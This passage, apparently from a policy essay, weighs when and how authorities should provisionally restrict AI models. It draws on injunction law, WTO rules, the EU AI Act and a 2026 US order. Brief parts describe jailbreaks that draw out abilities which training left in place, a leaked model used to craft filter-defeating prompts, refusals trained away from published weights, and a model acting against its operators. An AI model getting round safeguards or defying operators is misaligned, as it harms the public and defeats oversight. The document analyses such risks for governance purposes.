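| 30 days, tests expose it half the time | $1,000 million | $50 million | 4.8% | Restrict, barely |
| 30 days, tests expose it one time in ten | $200 million | $50 million | 20% | Leave available |
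| 30 days, no useful test | Nothing | $50 million | 100% | Leave available |
| 5 days, tests always expose it, rivals supply 90% of the capability | $200 million | $8.3 million | 4.0% | Restrict |

In the last row, a quick, reliable test makes a restriction worthwhile in a case where a 30-day restriction would not have been.

The calculation is different when a system causes harm steadily, as an image generator does when people use it every day to make fake nude images of strangers. Each day of restriction then prevents a day of harm, whether or not anyone runs a test. But if the restriction is worthwhile on the first day and nobody learns anything new, it will be just as worthwhile on day 300, so the authority will never have a reason to lift it based on this calculation.

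Testers can often study a model while it is still on sale, so the authority needs to know how much irreversible harm would happen before the results arrive. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own servers, and only $100 million of the $2 billion in harm would occur in the first 30 days. At a 5 per cent probability of danger, waiting costs an expected $5 million and restricting costs $47.5 million, so the authority should order the tests and leave the model available. But if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall, waiting risks the whole $2 billion.

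Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, similarly adds learning as a third variable, beside the costs of acting and of not acting. A court learns partly from the lawsuit, as documents and expert reports come in, and partly from events outside it. When someone challenges a new regulation before it takes effect, each side predicts disaster if the other wins, and the judge can only compare the predictions. Bray suggests protecting the challenger while the regulation applies to everyone else, so that its real effects become visible.

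An authority could split access to an AI model in the same way, letting some customers use it while others wait. This would preserve some of the evidence that a complete withdrawal would cut off. It works better for some harms than for others. A few thousand vetted customers might reveal that a model gives bad medical advice, but they would reveal little about what criminals could do with it.

### Whether anyone can supply the numbers

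Posner's colleague Luther Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, objected that "we are never told how to measure P or Hp or Hd". Mullenix developed this objection into a full critique of the formula. Courts that tried to apply it produced no numbers. One judge, reluctant to "handicap a judicial contest", called the plaintiff's chance of stopping a takeover "a long shot" and refused the injunction. Another found a "moderate" risk of harm to the plaintiffs, a roughly equal risk to the defendant and a "rather low" chance of success. Mullenix concluded that the judges were doing what they had always done but making it look scientific.

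Mullenix also showed how easily the result changes. In Leubsdorf's welfare case, a judge who puts the claimant's chance of winning at 39 per cent should grant the order, because the probable losses are $62.40 for the claimant and $61 for the agency. At 38 per cent they are $60.80 and $62, and the judge should refuse. No judge can tell these probabilities apart. The result is just as sensitive to how the losses are valued. If $20 of extra welfare is worth only $20, each side has $100 at stake and the judge should refuse the order. If the claimant says the groceries are worth $35 a month, the judge should grant it even at 38 per cent. Lawyers would learn to inflate their clients' losses, and in the extreme case the highest bidder could buy an injunction. A developer that tells an authority how much a restriction would cost has the same incentive to exaggerate.

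Mullenix's deeper complaint is that a probability must be based on repeated events. An insurer can calculate life expectancy from thousands of similar deaths, but every lawsuit is different. Every frontier model is different too, so when a laboratory reports a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, it has not counted a hundred similar models and found that five were.

Posner and Leubsdorf had anticipated part of this. Leubsdorf conceded that hard figures are usually impractical, and Posner said that the formula was meant to show how the factors relate to each other, not to put judges in a "quantitative straitjacket". Mullenix thought Posner's defense disingenuous, on the grounds that a formula without quantities is useless. Douglas Laycock, a scholar of legal remedies whom Bray quotes, finds the formula helpful as a guide to what a judge is balancing, but misleading because each variable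 is a range of possible developments and not a single number. Judges can manage with rougher categories, such as a strong or weak case and harm that can or cannot be fixed.

Mullenix's example of the two percentage points is less damaging than it looks. Near the break-even the two courses are almost equally good, so a judge who picks the wrong one at 38 per cent adds only $1.20 to the probable loss. Large errors are the danger, and they are likely in AI policy. If the damage in the bank example could be anything from $500 million to $5 billion, the break-even could be anything from 9 per cent to 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent estimate could be above or below it.

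An authority in that position should work out which uncertain input could change the decision and investigate that one first, rather than pick one figure and present the result as a finding. In the bank example, the break-even rises from 2.4 per cent to 20 per cent if rival models can do the same thing. Testers could find out whether they can in days, and the answer would probably be more useful than a month of arguing about whether P is 4 per cent or 6 per cent.

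### Which gains and losses to count

Lichtman (2007), in *Irreparable Benefits*, argues that the formula covers only half of the problem. A mistaken injunction harms the defendant, but it can also give the plaintiff a gain that nobody can take back. A mistaken refusal likewise gives the defendant an undeserved gain. Lichtman's example is a company that continues its research during a patent dispute and later turns out to have been infringing. The patent holder has suffered a loss, and the infringer has also escaped the pressure to invent something different, which is one of the things patent law is for. Lichtman would therefore add the defendant's irreparable benefit (Bd) and the plaintiff's (Bp):

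P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

In the AI industry, if a restriction is wrongly delayed, a developer that sells a dangerous model for a year may gain a lead over competitors that held theirs back to make them safer, and others will notice that rushing gave it an advantage. After a wrongful restriction, the restricted developer's rivals keep the customers they gained. The prospect of gaining those customers gives rivals a reason to send the authority alarming reports.

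Ben-Shahar (2007) replies in *Against Irreparable Benefits* that courts already count these gains. Suppose a patent holder would earn $100 with an injunction and $40 without one, while the defendant would earn nothing with it and $25 without it. The injunction is worth $60 to the patent holder and costs the defendant $25. Refusing it would harm the patent holder by the same $60, so counting both the gain and the harm would count that amount twice. Ben-Shahar also points out that benefits are often easier to recover than harms. A court can look up what an infringer sold, but it has to guess what the patent holder would have sold without the competition.

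Lichtman had anticipated the charge of double counting and replied, in part, that the gain and the loss affect different people's incentives even when they are similar in size. Ben-Shahar accepts that incentives matter but would account for them when measuring the harm. If the defendant could have developed a lawful alternative worth $15, only $10 of its $25 loss was unavoidable and should count.

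In *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, Petty (2007) would count these benefits but give them less weight than harms, because people mind a loss about twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain. Petty then wonders whether it is worth adding factors to a test only to discount them.

Ben-Shahar makes the stronger argument about the arithmetic, and the point about unavoidable harm applies here because a developer that can keep selling its previous model during a restriction loses only the extra profit the new model would have earned. The availability of rival models reduces Hp for the same reason, so an authority that counts only marginal harm should also count only the developer's marginal losses. Lichtman's warning about incentives is still a good reason to check who supplied the evidence.

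### Preserving options or predicting the outcome

Lichtman and Bray disagree about which part of the calculation judges should trust most. Lichtman thinks judges should rely mainly on their prediction of who will win, because they are trained to evaluate arguments and evidence, whereas irreparable harm is by definition hard to measure. Bray thinks this prediction is the weakest part, because judges make it before the evidence is complete and will find it hard to change their view once they have announced it publicly. Bray cites a concurring opinion from the Montana logging case, in which both sides agreed that more than 1,600 acres would be logged without an injunction. They disagreed about how the logging would affect the forest, but the concurring judge still thought the harm was much easier to predict than the winner.

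In Bray's account, an interim order can preserve the court's options, preview its decision or bring that decision forward. To preserve options, a judge stops a party from doing something that would make the final ruling pointless, such as exporting a disputed Vermeer or publishing a trade secret. The judge must understand well what cannot be undone, but can be much less certain who is right. To preview the decision or bring it forward, the judge must forecast it accurately, and there are other ways to get a fast decision, such as an early trial. In an earlier article, *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, Bray complained that American courts were nevertheless moving towards forecasts and increasingly considered only the strength of the case.

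Bray would therefore ask only whether the claimant has raised a serious question, and then focus on the harms. Another proposal goes further and would grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's losses. In *Preliminary Injunctions*, Leubsdorf (2007) rejects that proposal and defends the original approach, in which courts consider both the strength of the claim and the irreparable harm.

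Brooks (2023) objects to the formula from the opposite direction. After a full trial, a judge who finds a regulation unlawful strikes it down, even if it seems to be good policy. Brooks sees no reason for the judge to weigh policy in the few months before that decision just because the law is still unclear. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that required many workers to be vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. The government said the rule would save over 6,500 lives, and employers said it would cost them billions. The Court replied, "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs." Brooks approves, and thinks judges should consider only the legal merits and how much room each choice leaves them to change course.

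Brooks also thinks the formula multiplies things that do not belong together. An engineer can multiply the chance of an accident by the harm it would do, because an accident that does not happen does no harm. But the harm from an injunction happens whether or not the court later finds it lawful. Brooks compares the formula to a doctor who diagnoses obesity by multiplying a patient's body mass index by their waist size.

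This criticism has less force when an agency uses the formula for AI. The agency's P is the chance that a model is dangerous, which is a factual question, and the legislature can instruct the agency to weigh costs. But Brooks does identify a real gap, which is that the formula counts the cost of a restriction only if the restriction proves mistaken. This makes sense in a lawsuit, because a defendant who loses had no right to the profits. But when an authority restricts an AI model, customers who used it for translation lose something even if the model really was dangerous. An authority that counts their loss whether or not the model is dangerous should restrict only when P × Hp exceeds the whole of Hd. In the bank example, if all of the $50 million is a loss of this kind, the break-even rises from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent without rivals, and from 20 to 25 per cent with them. The correction is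 larger when the break-even is higher.

Bray's emphasis on preserving options is the sounder guide for AI when a step is irreversible. An official does not need a confident forecast to know that published weights cannot be recalled. But a restriction also destroys options, because a frontier model loses its value quickly and a small developer may not survive the delay. The authority therefore cannot assume that restricting a model always keeps its options open.

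### The risks that precaution creates

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Slow approval of new medicines protects some patients from harmful drugs, but others die of diseases that a delayed drug would have treated. A regulator who considers only the first group will feel cautious but may still cause deaths. Winter and Bullock make the same point about nuclear energy in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance. They blame heavy regulation for keeping cheap nuclear power off the market, and think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

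Such losses belong in Hd, but officials may leave them out because nobody can name the people whom an unavailable product would have helped. Suppose the model in the bank example also helps banks find weaknesses to repair, and a month of this work would prevent $1 billion of damage from other attacks. A wrongful restriction would then cost $1.05 billion, and the break-even would rise from 2.4 per cent to about 34 per cent. This problem arises with any AI system that helps defenders as well as attackers, and an authority that leaves the defenders out of its calculation will restrict such systems far too often.

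Winter and Bullock add that regulations tend to persist. Even a small chance of that raises the expected cost of a wrongful restriction. If one 30-day restriction in four lasted a year, that cost would be about $190 million, and the break-even probability of danger would be close to 9 per cent. The government would then have to leave the model available at a probability of 5 per cent, unless it could credibly promise to lift the restriction on time.

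They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They want strong institutions with flexible legal powers and good access to information. Building these institutions takes years, they argue, so a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will have started too late. They consider the cost minor because even a 5 per cent chance of improving such a large transition would justify it.

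In the bank example, if tests expose a dangerous model only one time in ten, the government should leave the model alone and accept an expected loss of $100 million. If they expose it nine times in ten, a restriction averts an expected $90 million in losses at an expected cost of $47.5 million. Better testing is therefore worth $42.5 million in this one decision, and the government can use the same laboratory for the next model.

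But even while a government builds capacity, an official with a suspicious model and no laboratory must still decide whether to restrict it or wait. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once serious dangers appear, and a well-prepared government would want provisional restrictions among the powers it has ready.

### Extreme harms with unknown probabilities

The formula is least reliable for the harms that people fear most. Suppose the danger is a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, and a wrongful restriction still costs $50 million. The break-even probability is then one in 200,000. An official would have to guess whether the real probability is one in 20,000, which would justify the restriction, or one in two million, which would not, because no test could distinguish between them.

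If the harm is infinite, the break-even is zero, and any possibility of disaster justifies a restriction that gives up only finite benefits. Winter and Bullock discuss a version of this argument, with an "infinite" loss such as the extinction of all life. They call it theoretically sound but doubt that it settles much about AI. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall danger if authoritarian states continued the research. Advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible benefits could be infinite too, and the formula would then give no answer.

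These replies are stronger against a general halt to AI development than against a short restriction on one model. Delaying a single model by a month is unlikely to deprive humanity of its chance to prevent a nuclear war. The argument about foreign research concerns marginal harm, and it applies only if someone abroad already has a comparable model or will have one soon.

Sunstein also allows an exception for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign it a probability, it can be reasonable to guard against that outcome first, as long as officials also consider the precaution's downsides. An authority should first require specific and credible evidence about the model in question, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe and give it a one in 100,000 chance. If the evidence meets that standard, the authority should look for the cheapest restriction that would give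 testers time to get an answer. A mistaken five-day restriction would cost $8.3 million, an amount most governments could defend.

The frequency of false alarms also matters. At $8.3 million each, a hundred a year would cost $830 million. If no test could settle whether the danger is real, even five days would be wasted, and legislators would have to decide openly whether to accept a risk that nobody can measure.

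## Choosing what to restrict and how narrowly

An authority that decides to act can do anything from asking a developer for extra usage records to stopping a training run. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) lists twenty ways a company that runs its AI models on its own servers can limit a model after release if it discovers a problem. A government could order most of the same steps. The nine measures described here run roughly from lightest to heaviest, and an authority can combine them.

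### Measures that keep the system available

With extra monitoring, the developer keeps fuller records of how people use the system, looks for suspicious patterns and reports them. Lawful users lose some privacy but no access. A developer that already keeps logs can start within a day and stop just as easily. Monitoring prevents harm only if someone can step in before the damage, so it works better against fraud, which takes many attempts, than against a single answer that completes a weapon design.

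Stronger safeguards block dangerous outputs, such as the genome of a virus or code that looks like malware. They also block some honest requests, which virologists and security engineers will notice most. A developer can tighten an existing filter in hours and loosen it later, but a new filter may take weeks to build and test. Developers can also retrain the model to refuse. *Deployment Corrections* notes that one common method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. A jailbreak may therefore still bring them out.

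Removing one function works well when the harm comes from something the developer can switch off separately, such as image editing or fine-tuning (extra training that customers give a model for their own purposes). The change can take effect the same day and is easy to undo, and only people who used that function lose anything. But many dangerous abilities are not separate functions. For example, a model uses the same ability to find flaws in a bank's software whether it is helping the bank or a thief.

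An authority can limit volume or tool access by having the developer cap requests per hour or stop the model from browsing the web, running code or operating other software. This slows down harms that depend on scale or on the model acting by itself, such as mass phishing, but does little about harms that need only one good answer. These limits are quick to impose and lift, and they mainly burden businesses whose products send thousands of requests.

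*Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, making it practical for customers to build agents that work without supervision. Somebody uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. Several months later, after identifying the culprits and restricting them directly, it lifts the limit again.

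### Limits on who can use the system

Limiting access to vetted users keeps a dangerous ability away from strangers while letting hospitals, researchers and security teams continue to use it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in this way. A developer can impose this restriction within hours if it already has a list of approved customers, but vetting thousands from scratch takes much longer. The developer can ease the restriction gradually by approving more users. Unvetted users lose access, and small firms may wait longest because the developer doesn't know them. Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders remain a risk.

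A regional block cuts off users in one country or territory. It suits harms to the users themselves or harms that break a local law. It doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using the system to attack a local bank. A developer can impose or lift the block within a day, but users can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from somewhere else.

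Italy provides some evidence about how such a block works. In spring 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the code that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe posted on GitHub. The Italians' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the block increased. A commentary from Bocconi University mentions reports that VPN downloads rose by 400 per cent.

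The 50 per cent figure is an early estimate. The economists replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which also examines the quality of the code. If the programmers recovered because they found a way back to ChatGPT, the block did little harm to their work after the first few days, but it also did little to protect them. Some may instead have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

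### Full withdrawal and restrictions inside the company

Full withdrawal ends all harm that comes through the developer's own service. The developer can do it in minutes and reverse it as fast, although customers who left may not return. It also takes the system away from every lawful user and breaks other companies' products that depend on it. *Deployment Corrections* warns that in some industries this could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on either of them. Withdrawing a model after a year of use is much more disruptive. Offering the previous model as a replacement reduces the disruption, provided that it doesn't have the same fault.

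After a withdrawal, the developer's staff may still be using the model to write code or design its successor. Stopping internal use prevents harm from employees who misuse the model and from a model that acts against instructions on the company's network. If the model was never released, customers lose nothing directly, but the developer loses a research tool. The company can comply within hours and resume later, though outsiders will find it hard to check whether it has complied. The order should exempt tests on isolated computers, because those tests could settle whether the model is dangerous.

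Stopping training prevents developers from completing a more capable model, but it doesn't affect models that already exist, so current users keep what they have. The authority has to rely on a forecast of what the finished model would do, because nobody can test it yet. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can pause quickly and resume from the last copy. They cannot recover the lost time or, if they had no other work for their computers, the cost of leaving them idle.

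### How American courts fit an order to the harm

In *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over a presidential order on birthright citizenship, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) repeated that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Complete relief is the most a judge can give, and a judge may give less. A plaintiff who wants a broader remedy needs a stronger case.

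Sometimes a judge cannot help the plaintiff without helping other people too. The Court's example is a woman who plays loud music all night. If one neighbour sues, the only practical order is to turn the music down, which also lets the other neighbours sleep. Their benefit is incidental, and only the neighbour who sued can enforce the order.

Sometimes a court can protect one person from an AI system only by restricting what the system does to everyone. Suppose an actor sues because people are using an image generator to make fake nude pictures of her. If the developer can reliably block her face, the order should require only that. If no filter can do that, the judge may have to bar the generator from making fake nudes of anyone. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that *Trump v. CASA* left open several routes to broad relief, including class actions, so a large group of victims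 could still ask for wider protection.

The Court had already applied the idea of a minimum remedy to a product under study. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Department of Agriculture had approved a herbicide-resistant alfalfa without first completing the environmental study that the law required. Growers of conventional alfalfa sued, and a lower court stopped almost all new planting until the study was finished and barred the department from allowing even limited planting in the meantime. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the lower court should not have ruled out a partial and temporary approval, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*. The growers conceded that cancelling the approval alone would have protected them. Adding an injunction was, in the words JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically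 modified seed* (2010) quotes, "a drastic and extraordinary remedy".

The alfalfa order was formally a permanent injunction, but it was meant to last only until the study was complete, so it was much like a provisional restriction. An authority that withdraws an AI model during testing should keep the option of readmitting it for low-risk uses while the tests continue.

### Consistency and the less restrictive alternative

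The sanitary agreement has two rules on fit. Under Article 5.5, a state must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences in how much protection it seeks in comparable situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Under Article 5.6, a measure must not restrict trade more than is required to reach the protection that the state has chosen. A footnote in the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* turns Article 5.6 into a three-part test. A measure is too restrictive only if there is an alternative that

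1. is reasonably available, given what is technically and economically feasible;
2. achieves the state's chosen level of protection; and
3. is significantly less restrictive to trade.

The country that complains has to prove all three. As Prévost points out, a small difference in the effect on trade is not enough.

*Australia–Salmon* (1998) involved both rules. Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to protect its own fish from disease, and Canada challenged the ban. Australia meanwhile admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which the evidence suggested were at least as likely to bring in disease. The WTO Appellate Body held that these situations were comparable because they carried a risk of at least one disease in common. Australia could not justify the difference in treatment and lost under Article 5.5. The Appellate Body noted three warning signs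 that the ban was really a trade barrier: the difference in treatment was arbitrary, it was large because Australia banned salmon but admitted the other fish, and no adequate risk assessment supported the ban.

The result under Article 5.6 was less clear. A 1996 government report had listed five ways to handle imported salmon, from heat treatment to removing the guts. The WTO panel that first heard the case concluded that at least one of them would protect Australia well enough with less effect on trade. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, partly because the panel had inferred Australia's goal from the strictness of its existing rules. A total ban implies a goal of zero risk, but Australia had said it wanted a "very conservative" level of protection "while not based on a zero-risk approach", so the alternatives had to meet only this lower goal. The Appellate Body left open whether they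 did, because the 1996 report had not evaluated how much each option would reduce the risk.

Australia and Canada settled in May 2000. Their agreement, recorded in the letter *Dispute Settlement* (2000), allows imports under conditions instead of banning them.

An authority restricting an AI model should therefore state its goal before it chooses a measure. The Appellate Body found that states have an implied duty to do this. The goal does not have to be a number, but it must be specific enough to test alternatives against. "Keep the public safe" would be too vague. "People without scientific training should not get working instructions for growing a dangerous virus" is specific enough for testers to compare a biology filter with a full withdrawal. The authority should also have them test the less restrictive options, because otherwise it will have a list like Australia's without knowing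 which items on it work.

A developer can help with this comparison. Under Article 4 of the agreement, an importing state must accept a different measure if the exporter objectively demonstrates that it gives the same protection. Syzov reports that xAI, in its suit against Minnesota's law on fake nude images, argued that far less restrictive alternatives would serve the same purpose. Under a rule like Article 5.6, xAI would have to name such an alternative and show that it works.

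Hoekman and Trachtman (2010), in *Continued suspense*, read the sanitary agreement mainly as a check on discrimination. Under these rules, a government that openly aims for zero risk can still reject almost any alternative as inadequate. A legislature that wants AI restrictions to be proportionate would also have to require the authority to justify its goal, for instance by comparing harms with Posner's formula.

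### Orders against a function and blocks on a whole service

The Amsterdam judgment on Grok left users free to translate, write code and make ordinary pictures, whereas Italy's 2023 order led to users losing access to ChatGPT entirely. The Bocconi commentary criticises the Italian order because the authority did not explain how it had weighed users' interest in access.

The difference partly reflects the harms involved. A court can describe an image of someone undressed and order a company to stop producing such images. The Italian authority objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data, including for training, which no single ChatGPT feature controlled. A narrower order might have stopped OpenAI from keeping new conversations or serving children, but it would not have addressed data already used in training.

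A block on a whole service is also easier to enforce, since an official can check it by trying to log in. Checking whether a developer has removed one function takes repeated attempts to make it work. An authority without testers may therefore choose a broad measure only because it can verify compliance. A better solution is to order the narrow measure first and specify a broader one that takes effect if tests show that the function still works.

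### When a developer cannot tell users apart

A rule that restricts only some users can lead a developer to withdraw a model from everyone. A developer sees an account, a payment card and an internet address, none of which proves a person's nationality, age or profession. It may know nothing about people who reach the model through another company's app. If serving one prohibited person brings a heavy penalty, the developer's safest course is to serve nobody. The US order of June 2026, which depended on users' nationality, led Anthropic to withdraw two models entirely.

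The same problem can arise with the people a rule protects. The Amsterdam court prohibited Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands, but Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, so Offlimits (2026) reads the order as a worldwide ban on the function. That is only the claimant's interpretation, but it is hard to see how xAI could comply otherwise without a reliable way to recognise Dutch residents.

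Before issuing such a rule, an authority should ask the developer how it would identify the group and how long that would take. If the developer has no method, the authority can allow time to set up identity checks, or accept reasonable checks even though a few people will get past them. If the authority can do neither, it should count the losses of all users when it weighs the restriction's drawbacks, because the restriction will affect all of them.

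### When equal models remain available

As in the bank example, restricting one model achieves little if rival models can do the same thing. Switching is especially easy with AI because many models accept the same plain-language requests, and a person who loses access to one can open an account with another in minutes. Lawful customers may find it harder. A hospital that has built one model into its records system cannot replace it quickly because it must test the new model and wait for approval, steps a fraudster can skip. A restriction on a single model can therefore hinder honest users more than the people it targets.

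Substitutes include older versions of the same model and models that anyone can download. A weaker substitute can also make a stronger model more dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* describes another hypothetical case, in which thieves leak a capable but less advanced model and people use it to develop prompts that defeat the filters on a rival company's better one. The rival cannot fix its filters fast enough and has to withdraw its model, even though the model itself has not changed.

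Article 5.5 suggests that once testers have compared the models on the same dangerous task, the authority should treat similar results alike or explain why it doesn't. Prévost lists reasons that tribunals have considered for unequal treatment, including differences in the level of risk and in how hard the risk is to control. A model with weak safeguards could warrant a stricter measure than an equally capable rival with strong ones. If the authority cannot give such a reason, it should suspect that it is repeating Australia's mistake with the herring.

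### Why published weights have to be restricted in advance

Nearly all of the measures above depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, where it can read, filter, count or refuse each request. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see these users or cut off their access. They can remove the filters, and with some further training they can often stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

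An authority can still order websites to take down the model's files and cloud companies to stop running the model. These orders inconvenience casual users but do not reach the copies that people have already made, and anyone with a copy can upload the files again.

The authority therefore has to act before the developer publishes the model's weights. It can do so narrowly, by ordering the developer to delay publication while letting it offer the model through its own service. Most customers keep access, and the developer can tighten or relax the other measures as evidence arrives. The delay burdens researchers who need to examine the weights and organisations that cannot send confidential data to an outside company. It also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure, since a thief who posts them online causes the same irreversible loss of control.

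### Matching the restriction to the harm

The table gives a starting point for common types of harm and the result that would justify a heavier measure.

| Type of harm | Start with | Go further if |
|---|---|---|
| One function produces illegal content, such as fake nude images | Switch off that function | Tests still produce the content: withdraw the product that contains it |
| Fraud or cyberattacks on a large scale | Caps on volume and tool access, with monitoring | Attackers spread their work over many accounts: vetted users only |
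| Rare but grave help, such as with a biological weapon | A filter on the subject, with access for vetted experts | Testers keep getting past the filter: full withdrawal |
| Harm to users in one country | A change to the service there, or a regional block | Many users get around the block: change the service everywhere |
| A model acts against its operators' instructions | No tool access, and internal use only in isolated tests | The fault persists and a stronger successor is in training: pause that training |
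| Any grave harm from a model whose weights are about to be published | Delay publication but allow use on the developer's servers | The hosted model proves dangerous too: use the row for that harm |

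## Deciding who imposes the restriction and under what authority

A court, a regulator, a government using its security powers, or the developer itself can restrict an AI system. They differ in how quickly they can act, how well they understand the model, whether they have a stake in the outcome, and who can hold them accountable.

| Who restricts | Speed | Technical knowledge | Independence | Accountability |
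|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Limited to what the two sides submit | High | Public reasons and a right of appeal |
| Regulator | Days to months, depending on what it must prove first | High if it has skilled staff and access to the model | Fairly high, unless its experts rely on the industry for work | Published powers and review by courts |
| Government using security powers | Hours or days | High on hacking and weapons | Independent of the developer but open to political pressure | Weak when the rules and evidence are secret |
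| Developer | Minutes | Highest | Low | Mainly to its owners and customers |

A court is the most independent of these bodies, but it has to wait for someone to bring a legal claim. Offlimits could sue over Grok because it had run its own tests and the images were already illegal. Nobody is in that position when a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, because the possible victims don't know that they would be harmed and the developer may have broken no law. A legislature that wants someone to act on such a danger has to give the first decision to another body and let the courts review it.

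### What the European Commission can do

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act authorizes the European Commission, the Union's executive, to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can do this to check that a developer is following the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model.

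Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. These powers could give a regulator much of the technical knowledge that courts lack.

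Article 93 sets out what the Commission can ask for. According to the text in Holistic AI's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, it can request that a developer

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"; or
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. Before making a request, it can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

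The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk even if the developer has broken no rules, but only after an evaluation. This takes time because the Commission has to specify the access it needs, find experts and wait for their results. It can save some time by using experts from a standing list or from its scientific panel.

Article 5(3) of the new regulation provides a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if

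1. it has not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine;
2. the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers; and
3. it has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on a first look the developer appears to have broken the Act.

### Danger without a breach

The third condition leaves a gap. In the earlier example, a laboratory seemed to get help with a biological weapon from a new model. Suppose the developer had carried out every test the Act requires, reported the results honestly and installed sensible filters. The matter would be urgent and the possible damage serious, but the Commission could not use Article 5(3) because it would have no infringement to point to. "Prima facie" reduces the amount of proof the Commission needs, but it must still have evidence of a breach as well as of danger.

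One way the Commission might try to get around this is through the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and mitigate systemic risks. It could argue that a dangerous model is a sign that its developer failed to do so. That will often be plausible, but the Commission would have to accuse a developer of wrongdoing just to get time for a test, and the accusation is weak if the developer took every reasonable step.

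The Commission could instead rely on Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request a model's withdrawal whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would not require the Commission to find a breach or conduct an evaluation first. A developer would probably object that requesting a withdrawal cannot require less evidence than requesting a mitigation such as a better filter.

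Article 5(3) therefore works more like an injunction than like Article 5.7 of the sanitary agreement, which does not require a state to blame anyone. A developer could also challenge the power itself, because the Commission put it in an implementing regulation based on provisions of the AI Act about how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings. A court might want a clearer basis in the Act for an order that keeps a product off the market.

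The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, commented on a draft of the regulation in April 2026. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), it strongly supported the interim power and called it consistent with the precautionary principle. The institute asked for two changes to the article but did not ask the Commission to drop the infringement condition.

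Despite a request to do so, the final text does not confirm that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. The omission may not matter much because, as Uuk acknowledged, keeping a model off the market is only an example of what the Commission can order.

The institute also wanted the Commission to keep the power after it opens proceedings, and called the limit "an arbitrary constraint". The Commission kept the limit, so an official who thinks an emergency order may become necessary has a reason to delay opening a formal case. If new evidence of danger emerges after the case has begun, the Commission has to rely on Article 93 instead.

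The institute had more success on the independence of experts. Every expert must now declare their interests, and the Commission may dismiss one whose independence is in serious doubt. The institute had wanted compulsory dismissal and a 12-month ban on experts joining AI developers afterwards. The article on experts includes neither, so an evaluator could still hope for a job at the company whose model they are judging.

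### The American order of 2 June 2026

The United States has no comparable statute. President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends sensitive government networks, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking could therefore fall outside the review.

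Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft and the signed order both stated that they did not authorise a mandatory licence.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the model's release to trusted partners, although press reports described them as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public might never get it if the developer and the government agreed. The article also explains that the review had to be voluntary because the order cites no particular statute,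 and courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without a statutory basis.

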